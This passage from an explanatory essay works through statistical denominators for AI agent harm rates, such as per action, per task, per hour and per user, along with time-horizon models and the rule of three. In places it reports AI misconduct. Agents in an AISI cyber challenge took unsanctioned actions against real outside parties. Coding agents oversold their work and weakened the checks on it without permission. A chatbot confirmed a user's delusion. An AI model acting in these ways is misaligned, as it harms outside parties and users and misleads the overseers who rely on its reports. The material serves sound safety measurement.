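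An agent's actions are the equivalent of doses. Actions are much smaller than tasks, so a rate per action will usually look reassuringly low. A short calculation converts it into a risk per task.

Let p be the chance that one action does harm, and n the number of actions in the task. Each action is harmless with a chance of 1 − p. If the actions are independent, the chance that all n are harmless is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. In every other case there is at least one harm:

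**chance of at least one harm = 1 − (1 − p)^n**

With one harm per 10,000 actions, the results are:

| Actions in the task | Chance of at least one harm |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2% |
| 200 | 2.0% |
| 2,000 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 63% |

For a short task, the chance of at least one accident is almost exactly n × p, where n is the number of actions and p is the chance of an accident per action. A task of 200 actions at 1 in 10,000 therefore has a 2% chance. For long tasks the chance is lower than n × p, because some tasks have several accidents while others have none. Someone who gives an agent fifty 200-action tasks lets it take 10,000 actions in total, which carries a 63% chance of at least one accident.

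The formula is the per-step version of the one for patient-days, and it also assumes that the risk is constant, whatever has happened earlier in the task. That assumption is doubtful for an agent. Every later deletion is dangerous if the agent has misunderstood which folder is temporary, whereas an agent that has understood may delete many files without doing any damage.

Suppose agents carry out 1,000 tasks of 200 actions each, again with one harm per 10,000 actions, for a total of 20 harms. If the harms occur independently, they will affect about 20 tasks, or 2%. If they occur five to a task, they will affect only 4 tasks, or 0.4%. The average number of harms per task is n × p in both cases, so it can be calculated from the rate per action without assuming independence. Calculating the share of tasks harmed, however, requires knowing how the harms cluster.

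One insurance proposal combines the risks of separate actions in a different way. In its simulated sessions, *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) gives each action a risk score, then takes a weighted mix of the average score and the average of the worst ones:

**session risk = (1 − κ) × average score + κ × average of the worst scores**

The weight κ (kappa) sets how much the worst actions matter. This sensibly keeps a single very dangerous action from disappearing among hundreds of safe ones. But neither average grows with session length, so a session of 2,000 actions would get the same score as one of 200 with the same mix. The compounding formula gives 18% for the longer session and 2% for the shorter one. Claims data could help show which method is more accurate, but the proposal doesn't treat any of the incident records it uses as direct evidence of how often agents would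 cause claims.

### Splitting one step into five

A rate per action is easy to lower without making anyone safer. Suppose an agent used to delete a folder with a single tool call. After a redesign it makes five calls, in which it looks up the location, lists the contents, checks the permissions, deletes the folder and reads the disk again. If every step grows in the same way and the extra calls prevent nothing, the figures change like this:

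| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Actions per task | 200 | 1,000 |
| Total actions | 1 million | 5 million |
| Harms | 100 | 100 |
| Harms per 10,000 actions | 1 | 0.2 |
| Harms per 100 tasks | 2 | 2 |

The company could truthfully announce an 80% fall in harms per action. Its customers would lose just as many files.

This can happen without cheating, because agents differ in how finely they divide their work. In the *TraceDance* recordings, Claude Code made more than twice as many tool calls per session as OpenClaw. If both agents did equal harm per session, Claude Code would have less than half OpenClaw's rate of harm per action. A more efficient agent can also have a higher rate per action. An agent that writes one script to rename a thousand files makes one call, where a clumsier agent makes a thousand. Similarly, if an agent stopped making pointless look-ups,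 its rate per action would rise, much as hospitals' infection rates rose when they removed the low-risk catheters.

If some of the extra calls are real checks, they may prevent accidents, and then the harms per task will fall as well. The two rates are connected in the same way as the hospital ones:

**harms ÷ tasks = (harms ÷ actions) × (actions ÷ tasks)**

A company that publishes its AI agent's harms per action should also publish the agent's actions per task. Readers could then tell whether the rate fell because the agent caused less harm or because it took more actions to do the same work.

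Not every company can count both tasks and actions. Anthropic can count the tool calls that pass through its API, the service through which other companies use its models. But it can't reliably link those calls into sessions, so it knows the number of actions much better than the number of tasks. It can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but that is one product used mainly for programming. The businesses that build agents on Anthropic's models are better placed to count both, if they keep the activity logs that Ezell and colleagues recommend for incident investigators.

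A sample of actions also overrepresents long tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. If 90 tasks have 10 actions each and 10 tasks have 200 each, the long tasks make up 10% of all tasks but 69% of all actions. If all of the long tasks and none of the short ones used a safeguard, it would appear to protect more than two thirds of the agent's work, even though 90% of users went without it (assuming one task each).

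### Actions that can do damage

Many of an agent's actions are unlikely to hurt anyone, and counting them dilutes the accident rate. One way to avoid this is to leave them out of the denominator, as hospitals leave out patients who were never at risk. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proposes a similar approach to insurance, in which every action with side effects would be priced separately.

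A narrower denominator counts only irreversible actions. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its API and had its model Claude classify them. About 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that share, 8,000 of the original million actions in the example above would be irreversible. If all 100 harms came from those 8,000, the rate would be 1 in 80 instead of 1 in 10,000. Splitting each step into five would not change this rate, since the agent would still delete each folder only once.

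A count of irreversible actions is harder to pad, but also harder to define. Whether a deletion is irreversible depends on whether somebody made a backup, which the agent's log may not show. Most emails to customers can't be recalled but do no harm. A wrong figure in a spreadsheet is easy to correct until someone relies on it, so the denominator would omit that action even if it led to harm. A company could also lower its rate by labelling more routine actions irreversible. Anthropic's own figure is approximate because the company could not inspect the underlying data by hand, for privacy reasons, and some of the actions may have been simulations or tests.

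Actions could also be grouped by whether they were supervised. In the same sample, 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. The second figure is an upper bound because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so at least 27% of calls were unsupervised. The apparent unsupervised share rose from 13% of calls on the simplest tasks to 33% on the most complex. An average action may therefore become riskier as agents take on harder jobs, which could make rates of harm per action less comparable over time.

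Lia and Dipta narrow the denominator in another way. For each hazard they planted, they report the share of runs in which the agent came across it. Suppose a misleading email reaches the agent in 60 of 100 runs and the agent obeys it in 24. The agent fails in 24% of all runs but in 40% of the runs in which it saw the email. An agent that read fewer emails would improve on the first figure without getting better at resisting bad instructions. Only the second figure measures resistance, though users also benefit when the agent never sees the email. Outside a test, nobody knows how many misleading emails are in an inbox, so a company could rarely calculate the second figure from real use.

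### Three denominators for medical AI

Santoro describes a similar choice for AI systems that help doctors with diagnosis and treatment. The smallest unit he considers is the model output, such as a risk score or a warning. A larger one is the AI-assisted decision, in which the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds to it. The largest is the patient encounter in which any AI system was active. Suppose 1,000 hospital stays involve 200 outputs and 5 such decisions each, and 10 patients come to harm:

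| Denominator | Number of units | Harms per 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | 200,000 | 0.05 |
| AI-assisted decisions | 5,000 | 2 |
| Patient encounters | 1,000 | 10 |

Counting outputs has the same weakness as counting an agent's actions. Most outputs stay in the background, where no clinician sees them, and a developer could multiply them by updating a risk score every minute instead of every hour. Encounters are the easiest to estimate from existing data, but counting them treats a stay in which the AI did something trivial the same as one in which it largely determined the diagnosis.

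Decisions seem the best of the three because each is a moment when the system could have changed the patient's care. Most electronic health records do not mark them, though Santoro thinks better logging could solve that. Better logging would not show whether the AI had caused the harm, because that would require comparing these patients with patients treated without it.

For agents, the nearest equivalent of an AI-assisted decision is an action that a person approves. Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so approved actions would be easy to log. But Anthropic found that users choose full automatic approval more often as they gain experience, from roughly 20% of sessions among new users to more than 40% among those with 750 sessions behind them. A rate per approved action would therefore leave out more of the work as users gained experience, particularly the work that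 nobody was checking.

### 122 runs at the AI Security Institute

Published figures on agents rarely come with a denominator, but the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) provided one for an incident in July 2026. AISI had run a cyber security challenge 122 times with seven models (*Incident Report*, 2026). In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the open internet against real people and organisations. AISI catalogued 19 such actions and found no evidence that they caused real-world harm, so they are incidents, not adverse events.

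The share of runs affected was 10 ÷ 122, or 8.2%, and the event rate was 19 ÷ 122, or 15.6 actions per 100 runs. Both figures are rates per run, not per tool call. AISI counted each distinct piece of behaviour as one action, which could easily have taken many calls.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other 2. The report also gives the number of runs for each model, which makes a comparison possible:

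| | Runs | Runs affected | Unsanctioned actions | Share of runs affected | Actions per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 | 20.9% | 39.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 | 2.9% | 5.7 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All models | 122 | 10 | 19 | 8.2% | 15.6 |

Mythos 5 took about seven times as many unsanctioned actions per run as GPT-5.6 Sol, slightly less than the ratio of their total counts. The overall figure of 8.2% is an average across the models and doesn't describe any single one. It depends on how AISI divided the runs among them, and would have been higher if Mythos 5 had been given more runs.

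The actions were also far from independent. Mythos 5 averaged about 0.4 unsanctioned actions per run (17 ÷ 43). If they had occurred at random, they would have affected about 33% of runs, or 14, by the exponential version of the compounding formula (1 − e^(−0.4)). They actually affected 9. AISI says the 19 actions came mostly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. That agent also left accounts and other material online that later agents found and used, so what happened in one run could change the risk in the next.

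Runs are otherwise an unusually good unit here, because every agent attempted much the same challenge. But in some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI thinks this contributed to the behaviour but does not fully explain it, since some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way. A fair comparison of the models would require knowing how many of each model's runs had the faulty prompt.

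AISI had also given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. It says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The 8.2% is therefore a rate for a hard challenge under permissive conditions, and multiplying it by the number of runs ordinary users start would be a mistake.

### Rates from real coding sessions

Rates from ordinary use are rarer. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and some from the researchers' own work. Of the SWE-chat sessions, 1.8% contained a severe case of overselling, in which the agent made its work sound more complete or better tested than it was. A severe case of the agent weakening the checks on its work without the user's permission occurred in 1.9%.

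A language model judged every session, and a different model then argued against each case the first had rated severe and could overturn the rating. This should remove many false alarms, but it can't recover cases that the first model missed, so the true share could be higher.

These rates measure bad conduct rather than harm, because a case counted as severe if it either had serious consequences or was especially flagrant. In one case, an agent recorded a list of product decisions that the user had never made. The user objected and the change was undone, so the consequences were slight, but the case still counted as severe because it was so flagrant. Like a medication error rate, a rate of bad conduct can be a useful early warning, but it doesn't measure how many people were hurt.

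The two percentages are shares of sessions, not counts of false claims, and some sessions may have contained both behaviours. The share of sessions with at least one of them was therefore between 1.9%, if the overlap was complete, and 3.7%, if there was none. The rates for individual models can't be used to rank them, because each model worked on a different and non-random set of sessions.

An agent also has more chances to oversell its work in a longer session. If a company's sessions contained ten times as much work as those in SWE-chat, and each tenth carried the same independent risk as a SWE-chat session, the 1.8% would become 1 − (1 − 0.018)^10, or about 17%. Clustering would lower that figure, but a company that gives its agents long assignments still can't assume the 1.8% applies to them.

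## Hours and users as denominators for AI agents

An agent has more chances to do harm in a long session than in a short one, so a company could divide its number of harms by hours of operation, much as hospitals divide theirs by patient-days. A patient-day is the same length for every patient, but software can run in many copies at once and at very different speeds, so an hour of an agent's work can mean three different things.

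### Clock time, agent-hours and human time

Suppose a company starts 100 copies of an agent at noon, each on a different task that would take a skilled person four hours. All the copies finish at one o'clock, and one of them does harm.

| Kind of hour | Hours | Harms per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time | 1 | 1,000 |
| Agent-hours | 100 | 10 |
| Human time | 400 | 2.5 |

Harms per hour of clock time is a poor measure of safety, because a company running 200 copies of an agent would expect twice as many harms per hour as a company running 100 copies of an equally safe one. Agents can also do a lot of work in a single day. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that testing one model takes about 1,000 runs, which in theory should finish in about a day.

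An agent-hour is one copy of an agent operating for one hour of clock time. Ten copies running for three hours make thirty agent-hours. Running more copies increases harms and agent-hours in proportion, so the rate of harms per agent-hour stays the same.

The rate does change when the agent gets faster. Suppose a new version does the same tasks in a quarter of the time and causes the same number of harms:

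| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hours per task | 2 | 0.5 |
| Agent-hours | 2,000 | 500 |
| Harms | 5 | 5 |
| Harms per 1,000 tasks | 5 | 5 |
| Harms per 1,000 agent-hours | 2.5 | 10 |

If a new version of an agent does the same work in a quarter of the time and causes the same harm, it looks four times as dangerous per hour. Hospitals that send patients home sooner have a similar problem, but they can rarely cut the average stay by three quarters. An agent's speed also varies greatly with the company that runs the model and the software around it, which is why METR does not report how long agents take on its tasks. Two companies could therefore report different rates for the same model doing the same work.

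Waiting time causes the opposite error. If each half-hour task also included an hour and a half of waiting for human approval, the new version would be back to 2,000 agent-hours and a rate of 2.5. An agent waiting for permission can't do much damage, so those hours are like the first days of a hospital stay, when by definition no hospital infection can begin. A company that publishes a rate per agent-hour should leave out waiting time, or at least report it separately.

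Human time avoids both problems. If a person would need four hours for each of the 1,000 tasks, both versions did 4,000 hours' worth of work and caused 1.25 harms per 1,000 hours. But somebody has to find out how long a person would take. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cyber security to attempt most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It thinks these averages are probably too long, because the contractors know less about the task than someone who does such work every day. For some tasks it relies on experts' estimates instead. No company could time people on every job its customers request, so it would have to estimate most of the times.

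Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but rises steadily outside that range. Suppose an agent causes 5 harms per 1,000 tasks, and this rate stays the same when its customers switch from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks that are hardly any harder for it. The rate per 1,000 human hours would fall from 100 to 10 without the agent becoming any safer.

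### The half-life model

Adding up hours assumes that every hour carries the same risk, which may be less true of agents than of patients. A denominator of 1,000 hours could cover 1,000 one-hour maths problems or a single long project, such as repairing a complicated program. METR does not regard the maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because an agent could do them separately. In the long project, each step depends on the earlier ones, so a mistake in the first hour can cause damage much later.

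Most evidence on how an agent's risk changes during a task is about failure rather than harm. METR measures an agent's "time horizon", the length of task that the agent should complete with a given chance of success. Task length is the time a person would need. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why success falls as tasks get longer. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human time, its chance of success decays like a radioactive material:

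**S(t) = 2^(−t/h)**

Here S(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours, and h is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% horizon. An agent with a half-life of two hours completes half of all two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks and a sixteenth of eight-hour tasks. Ord suggests that a long task may be a series of smaller ones, and that failing any of them means failing the whole task.

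The model also predicts how much shorter a task has to be for the agent to succeed 80% of the time. Setting S(t) to 0.8 and solving for t gives:

**80% horizon = h × ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32 × h**

If an agent has an 80% chance of completing each of three equal stretches of work, its chance of completing all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon.

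METR's measurements give a smaller fraction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which he considered close enough given the noise in the data. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, reports that 80% horizons are generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25.

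The gap remains in a much more capable model. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR reports a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of at least 5 hours 9 minutes. The measured ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is at most 0.19, because a longer 50% horizon would lower it. METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a later METR update, describes such capabilities as getting harder to measure. The figure for Mythos Preview is therefore weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the earlier ones.

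### Falling risk or a mix of tasks

Agents do worse on short tasks than the half-life model predicts from their 50% horizon, and better on long ones. That is what one would see if the risk of failure fell as the agent worked. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the idea of a constant hazard for this reason. He had seen METR's data fitted with a more flexible formula:

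**S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)**

If k is 1, this is the half-life model. The hazard falls during the task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The best fit for AI agents was a k of about 0.6, which would make the 80% horizon about 0.15 times the 50% horizon. The two figures for Mythos Preview imply a k of at most about 0.7.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same pattern even if the risk never changed during any of them, as Ord had pointed out in a footnote in 2025. Suppose half of the tasks at every length are easy, with a half-life of 64 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 4 hours:

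| Length of task | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 hours | 63% | 97% | 80% |
| 12 hours | 13% | 88% | 50% |

The 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, even though each task has a constant hazard. The hard tasks lower the average success rate even at short lengths. By 12 hours the agent already fails at nearly all of them, so lengthening tasks further mostly affects the easy ones, where success declines slowly.

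Tasks of similar length seem to differ in how hard they are for AI agents. METR found that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had varying results on the rest. Its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, so if these tasks were all equally hard per hour, each attempt would have had roughly a 50% chance of success. METR usually runs each task six times, and at those odds all six runs would have the same result only about 3% of the time.

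Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the usual curve of success against task length cannot determine whether the hazard stays constant or rises during a task. If the 80% horizon on METR's curve is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards and a mixture of tasks with rising hazards can both reproduce the curve exactly.

Repeated runs of the same task help show whether the risk falls as the agent works. If the hazard is constant, the chance that two runs of a six-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of a twelve-hour task succeeds, because the agent faces twelve hours of the same risk either way. This also holds for a mixture, provided that long tasks are no harder per hour than short ones. In the example above, both chances are 50%. If the risk fell as the agent worked, two six-hour runs would include the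 dangerous early hours twice, so the chance that both succeed would be lower than the chance that one twelve-hour run succeeds.

Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no statistically clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the older of METR's two data releases, the results suggested a rising hazard for the five most capable models. In the newer release, they suggested a rising hazard for nine of the ten most capable models when Zhao included all the tasks, but for none when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The test also assumes that runs of the same task are independent and that the mix of difficulty is the same at every task length. Neither assumption can be confirmed from the data. The hazard could appear to rise simply because tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people.

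A more direct approach is to give agents the same kind of task at several lengths. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did this in 10,664 runs. A constant risk per step fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success fell more suddenly, with strong models staying nearly perfect up to a critical length. But the study compared only constant risk, a sudden drop and a straight-line decline. None of these allows the risk per step to fall as a task goes on, so the comparison could not have favoured that pattern.

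A constant hazard is therefore a reasonable starting assumption for failures, but nobody has established it. Even if it were exactly right, it would not give a hazard per agent-hour, because Ord's half-life is measured in human time. Converting it would require knowing how fast the agent works.

### Failing a task is not the same as doing harm

METR scores its tasks automatically by whether the agent met the success criteria, so its time horizons measure competence rather than harm. An agent that gives up after an hour has failed, but it may have done no damage. Another might finish the job and delete somebody's photographs along the way.

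Task failures are also much more common than harms. If an agent attempts 1,000 tasks at its 50% horizon, it fails about 500. In the speed example, 1,000 tasks led to 5 harms. Even if all five happened during failed tasks, 99% of the failures would have been harmless. As with medication errors, a better model could halve the failures without preventing any of the five harms.

Harms may also occur at different points in a run than failures do. The Codex deletions, for example, mostly followed an attempt to set up a temporary folder, which an agent would probably do early in a run. If most harms happen early, many short tasks will produce more harms per hour than a few long ones, as with short hospital stays. A company could show whether this is true by publishing the number of harms at each stage of a run, as the Israeli researchers published infections by day of stay.

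Extrapolating from the half-life to rare events would be unreliable in any case. For a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes. But the more flexible formula with k and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, and Ord notes that their estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of 20. Estimating a harm rate of one in a thousand tasks would mean extrapolating even further from the middle of the curve.

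Test results may not apply to ordinary work either. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal AI use to argue that real work is much messier than benchmark tasks and that agents can handle only far shorter pieces of it. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

### What a weekly share of users leaves out

Companies with public chatbots often count their users by the week, so they can easily report harm as a share of weekly users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder puts this at about 1.2 million people, based on roughly 800 million weekly users.

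The weekly share is not enough to calculate the share of users who show these signs over a year. Suppose the same people used ChatGPT every week of the year. If the same 0.15% showed these signs each week, the yearly share would also be 0.15%. If a different 0.15% did so each week, it would be 52 × 0.15%, or 7.8%. The actual yearly share is probably between the two, since some people have long periods of distress and others have a single crisis.

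A per-user rate also counts someone who sends one message the same as someone who talks to the chatbot all day. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 goes badly and a million users each have 50 conversations a week. About 0.5% of them will have at least one bad conversation in a week. If another million people join and each have two conversations a week, the share falls to about 0.26%, although the chatbot has not changed and the original users are no safer.

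OpenAI also gives shares of messages. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appear for 0.07% of weekly users but in only 0.01% of messages. The share of messages is lower because one message with such signs is enough to count a user, while all of that user's other messages still add to the message total. If these users write as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages contains such signs. If they write four times as many, it is about one in 28. The same calculation doesn't work for the suicide figures, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, because the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and thoughts of suicide.

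OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve. Rare events are hard to count because even a good detector produces false alarms. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of users, those false alarms would make up two thirds of the reported 0.15%.

None of these percentages is a rate of harm caused by ChatGPT. People in despair may turn to a chatbot for the same reasons they turn to a friend or a helpline, and a helpline isn't dangerous just because many of its callers are suicidal. Mengesha and colleagues therefore used the 0.15% to estimate exposure, not harm.

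In OpenAI's tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an automatic grader judged that 91% of the new GPT-5 model's replies met the company's standards, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI says these error rates do not represent ordinary use, so multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million people would not reliably show how many received a substandard reply.

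### Rates per conversation

Dividing by conversations at least brings the denominator closer to what the chatbot did. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to look for "disempowerment" in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. By this they mean that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgments that are not really their own, or taking actions that conflict with their values.

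The researchers mostly measured the potential for this, because a transcript seldom shows what the person went on to believe or do. The most common severe kind was the potential to distort someone's view of reality, for example when Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot. It occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic reports severe potential to distort value judgments in 1 in 2,100 conversations, and severe potential to distort actions in 1 in 6,000.

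In a smaller set of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written. These signs appeared in 0.048% of conversations for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. Both figures are probably underestimates, because people who act on bad advice may not come back to say so. The researchers also looked for these signs in moderate cases, which were about five times as common as severe ones, so the 0.048% does not show that most of the severe cases (0.076%) led to harm.

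Many of the conversations in the denominator carried little risk. About 40% concerned software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds. The share was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle. If none of the severe distortions of reality occurred in the software conversations, excluding them would raise the rate from 0.076% to about 0.13%. An overall rate could therefore fall simply because more programmers had started using Claude.

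A rate per conversation also doesn't show how many people were affected. Out of 100,000 conversations, 76 would have severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Those could come from 76 people who had one each, or from four people who each returned to the same delusion in 19 conversations. The rate is the same in both cases, though the second might be worse for those involved. Anthropic recommends studying the problem by user, partly because safeguards that check one exchange at a time can miss a pattern that builds up.

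User reports would probably miss many of these harms. People gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, but users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them remained satisfied.

### People who never used the agent

People injured by hospital care are nearly always patients, so the denominator includes them. But an AI agent can harm people who have never used it. The agents in AISI's cyber security challenge acted against outside people and organisations. Some users sent former partners and relatives messages that Claude had written, and Anthropic lists escalated conflicts among the consequences. Anthropic looked for regret in the senders, so it would have missed distress in the recipients.

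Harms to people other than the user make a rate per user hard to interpret. Suppose an agent has 1,000 users, and one of them asks it to email an invoice. The agent attaches the wrong file and exposes the private details of 5,000 people. At most 0.1% of users have been harmed, but the number of people harmed is five times the number of users.

A company should therefore count harms to users separately from harms to others, so that the share of users harmed includes only users. For everyone else, the ideal denominator would be the number of people the agent could have affected, such as those whose data it could open, but few companies are likely to know that number. Dividing by tasks is more practical, because each task counts once no matter whom it harms. The company would still have to state whether the exposed file counts as one harm or 5,000.

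### Two agents in one ledger

The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison between two agents. In this invented example, both companies count harms in the same way over the same month:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Actions | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Agent-hours | 5,000 | 8,000 |
| Users | 2,000 | 400 |
| Harms | 10 | 12 |
| Harms per 1,000 tasks | **1** | 3 |
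| Harms per 10,000 actions | 1 | **0.6** |
| Harms per 1,000 agent-hours | 2 | **1.5** |
| Harms per 1,000 users | **5** | 30 |

Agent A has the lower rate per task and per user, and Agent B has the lower rate per action and per hour. B averages 50 actions and two hours per task, while A averages 10 actions and half an hour. B's users also give it ten tasks each, twice as many as A's users, so B's rate is three times A's per task and six times A's per user.

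Which agent is safer depends on whether B's tasks are bigger than A's. If both agents do the same kind of work, B is just slower and takes more steps, and its customers suffer three times as much harm for the same results. If B's average task would take a person more than three times as long as A's, B does less harm per hour of human work. The table doesn't show which is the case, so the companies would also have to estimate how long each agent's tasks would take a person.

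A customer with a job to delegate needs the harm rate per task, preferably for similar jobs, because the rate per user describes someone who uses the agent an average amount. Agent A's typical user gives it five tasks a month and can expect 0.005 harms a month, but a business that gives it 100 tasks a month can expect 0.1, or about one harm every ten months.

An operator, the company that runs the agent, needs the rate per agent-hour to decide how many people should be on duty to deal with accidents. If it keeps 500 copies of Agent A working around the clock, they run for 12,000 agent-hours a day and cause about 24 harms. 500 copies of Agent B would cause about 18. To prevent those harms, the operator also needs rates for particular kinds of action, such as deleting files or sending emails, so it knows which should require approval.

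An insurer needs to know the expected cost of claims for each unit it charges for. If it charges by the task, it multiplies the harms per task by the average cost of a harm. A business that plans to give Agent B 50,000 tasks a year can expect about 150 harms. At $2,000 each, they would cost $300,000, compared with $100,000 for Agent A. If the policy covers claims by outsiders, the insurer also has to count harms to them.

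A regulator needs the total number of harms, including harms to people who never used the agent, because a widely used agent can do a lot of damage even at a low rate. The regulator also needs the rate per task for comparable work to identify an unusually dangerous product. It should ask both companies for the first five rows of the table and calculate the rates itself. Otherwise A's company could publish only its rate per task and B's company only its rate per action, and each would appear to have the safer agent.

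## What a few accidents can show

In the comparison of two agents, Agent A caused 10 harms in a month and Agent B caused 12. If both companies repeated that month with the same agents and tasks, they would probably get different counts. An agent that causes 10 independent harms a month on average will cause 6 or fewer in about 13% of months and 14 or more in another 14%. When accidents are rarer, chance typically changes the count by a larger percentage.

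### No accidents so far

A count of zero gives a harm rate of zero, however little exposure there was. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, noted that surgeons using new keyhole methods were claiming series of operations without any deaths, or even any complications. They reminded these surgeons of a rule from Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* If none of n patients suffered a particular harm, a doctor can be 95% confident that its probability is no more than about 3/n:

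**95% upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ n**

This is the rule of three. Aronson's *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three* applies it to drug reactions. A reaction that nobody had in a trial of 100 people could still affect up to 3% of patients, and one that nobody had in a trial of 1,000 could affect up to 0.3%.

The rule follows from the compounding formula for an agent's actions. If each patient has a chance p of harm, the chance that none of n patients is harmed is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, so if the true risk were any higher, fewer than one in twenty such series would be free of harm. For 100 patients the limit is 2.95%, close to the 3% that the rule gives. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the rule only for more than 30 patients. For ten patients it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

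Five of the models in AISI's cyber security challenge took no unsanctioned actions, but they had only 44 runs between them. By the rule, the upper limit for their average rate is about 7% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had one affected run in 35 (2.9%), so the five models were not necessarily safer. If each of the five had about nine runs, the upper limit for any single model is about 28%.

The upper limit shows how bad the risk could be, and using it as an estimate can lead to odd conclusions. Suppose nobody died in 100 operations of a new kind and two patients died in 100 of the old kind. Someone who compared the rule's 3% for the new operation with the observed 2% for the old one would choose the old one, which had more deaths. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing methods like this, and adds that the rule overstates risk even more when people combine several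 risks. If 300 patients had none of ten possible complications, the rule gives a limit of 1% for each, which adds up to 10%. Applying the rule once to all ten together gives a limit of 1%, because none of the 300 patients had any of them.

The rule also leaves out anything known beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends including that information and argues that cautious upper limits can lead to worse decisions later. Suppose an agent's old version caused 10 harms in 100,000 tasks, and the new version has done 3,000 tasks without harm. The rule alone gives an upper limit of 1 in 1,000, while pooling the two records gives an estimate of about 1 in 10,000. But pooling assumes that the new version behaves much like the old one, which is often what the company is trying to find out. For a substantially new model, the rule of three is probably safer.

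### How much exposure a claim needs

The rule also works in reverse. To support a claim that harm is rarer than some rate, a company needs about three divided by that rate in harm-free exposure. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, made this calculation for self-driving cars. There were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on US roads in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no more dangerous, they would have to drive this far without a single death:

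**3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles**

By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher than the human rate. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without a death. That record could rule out only rates above about 230 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate.

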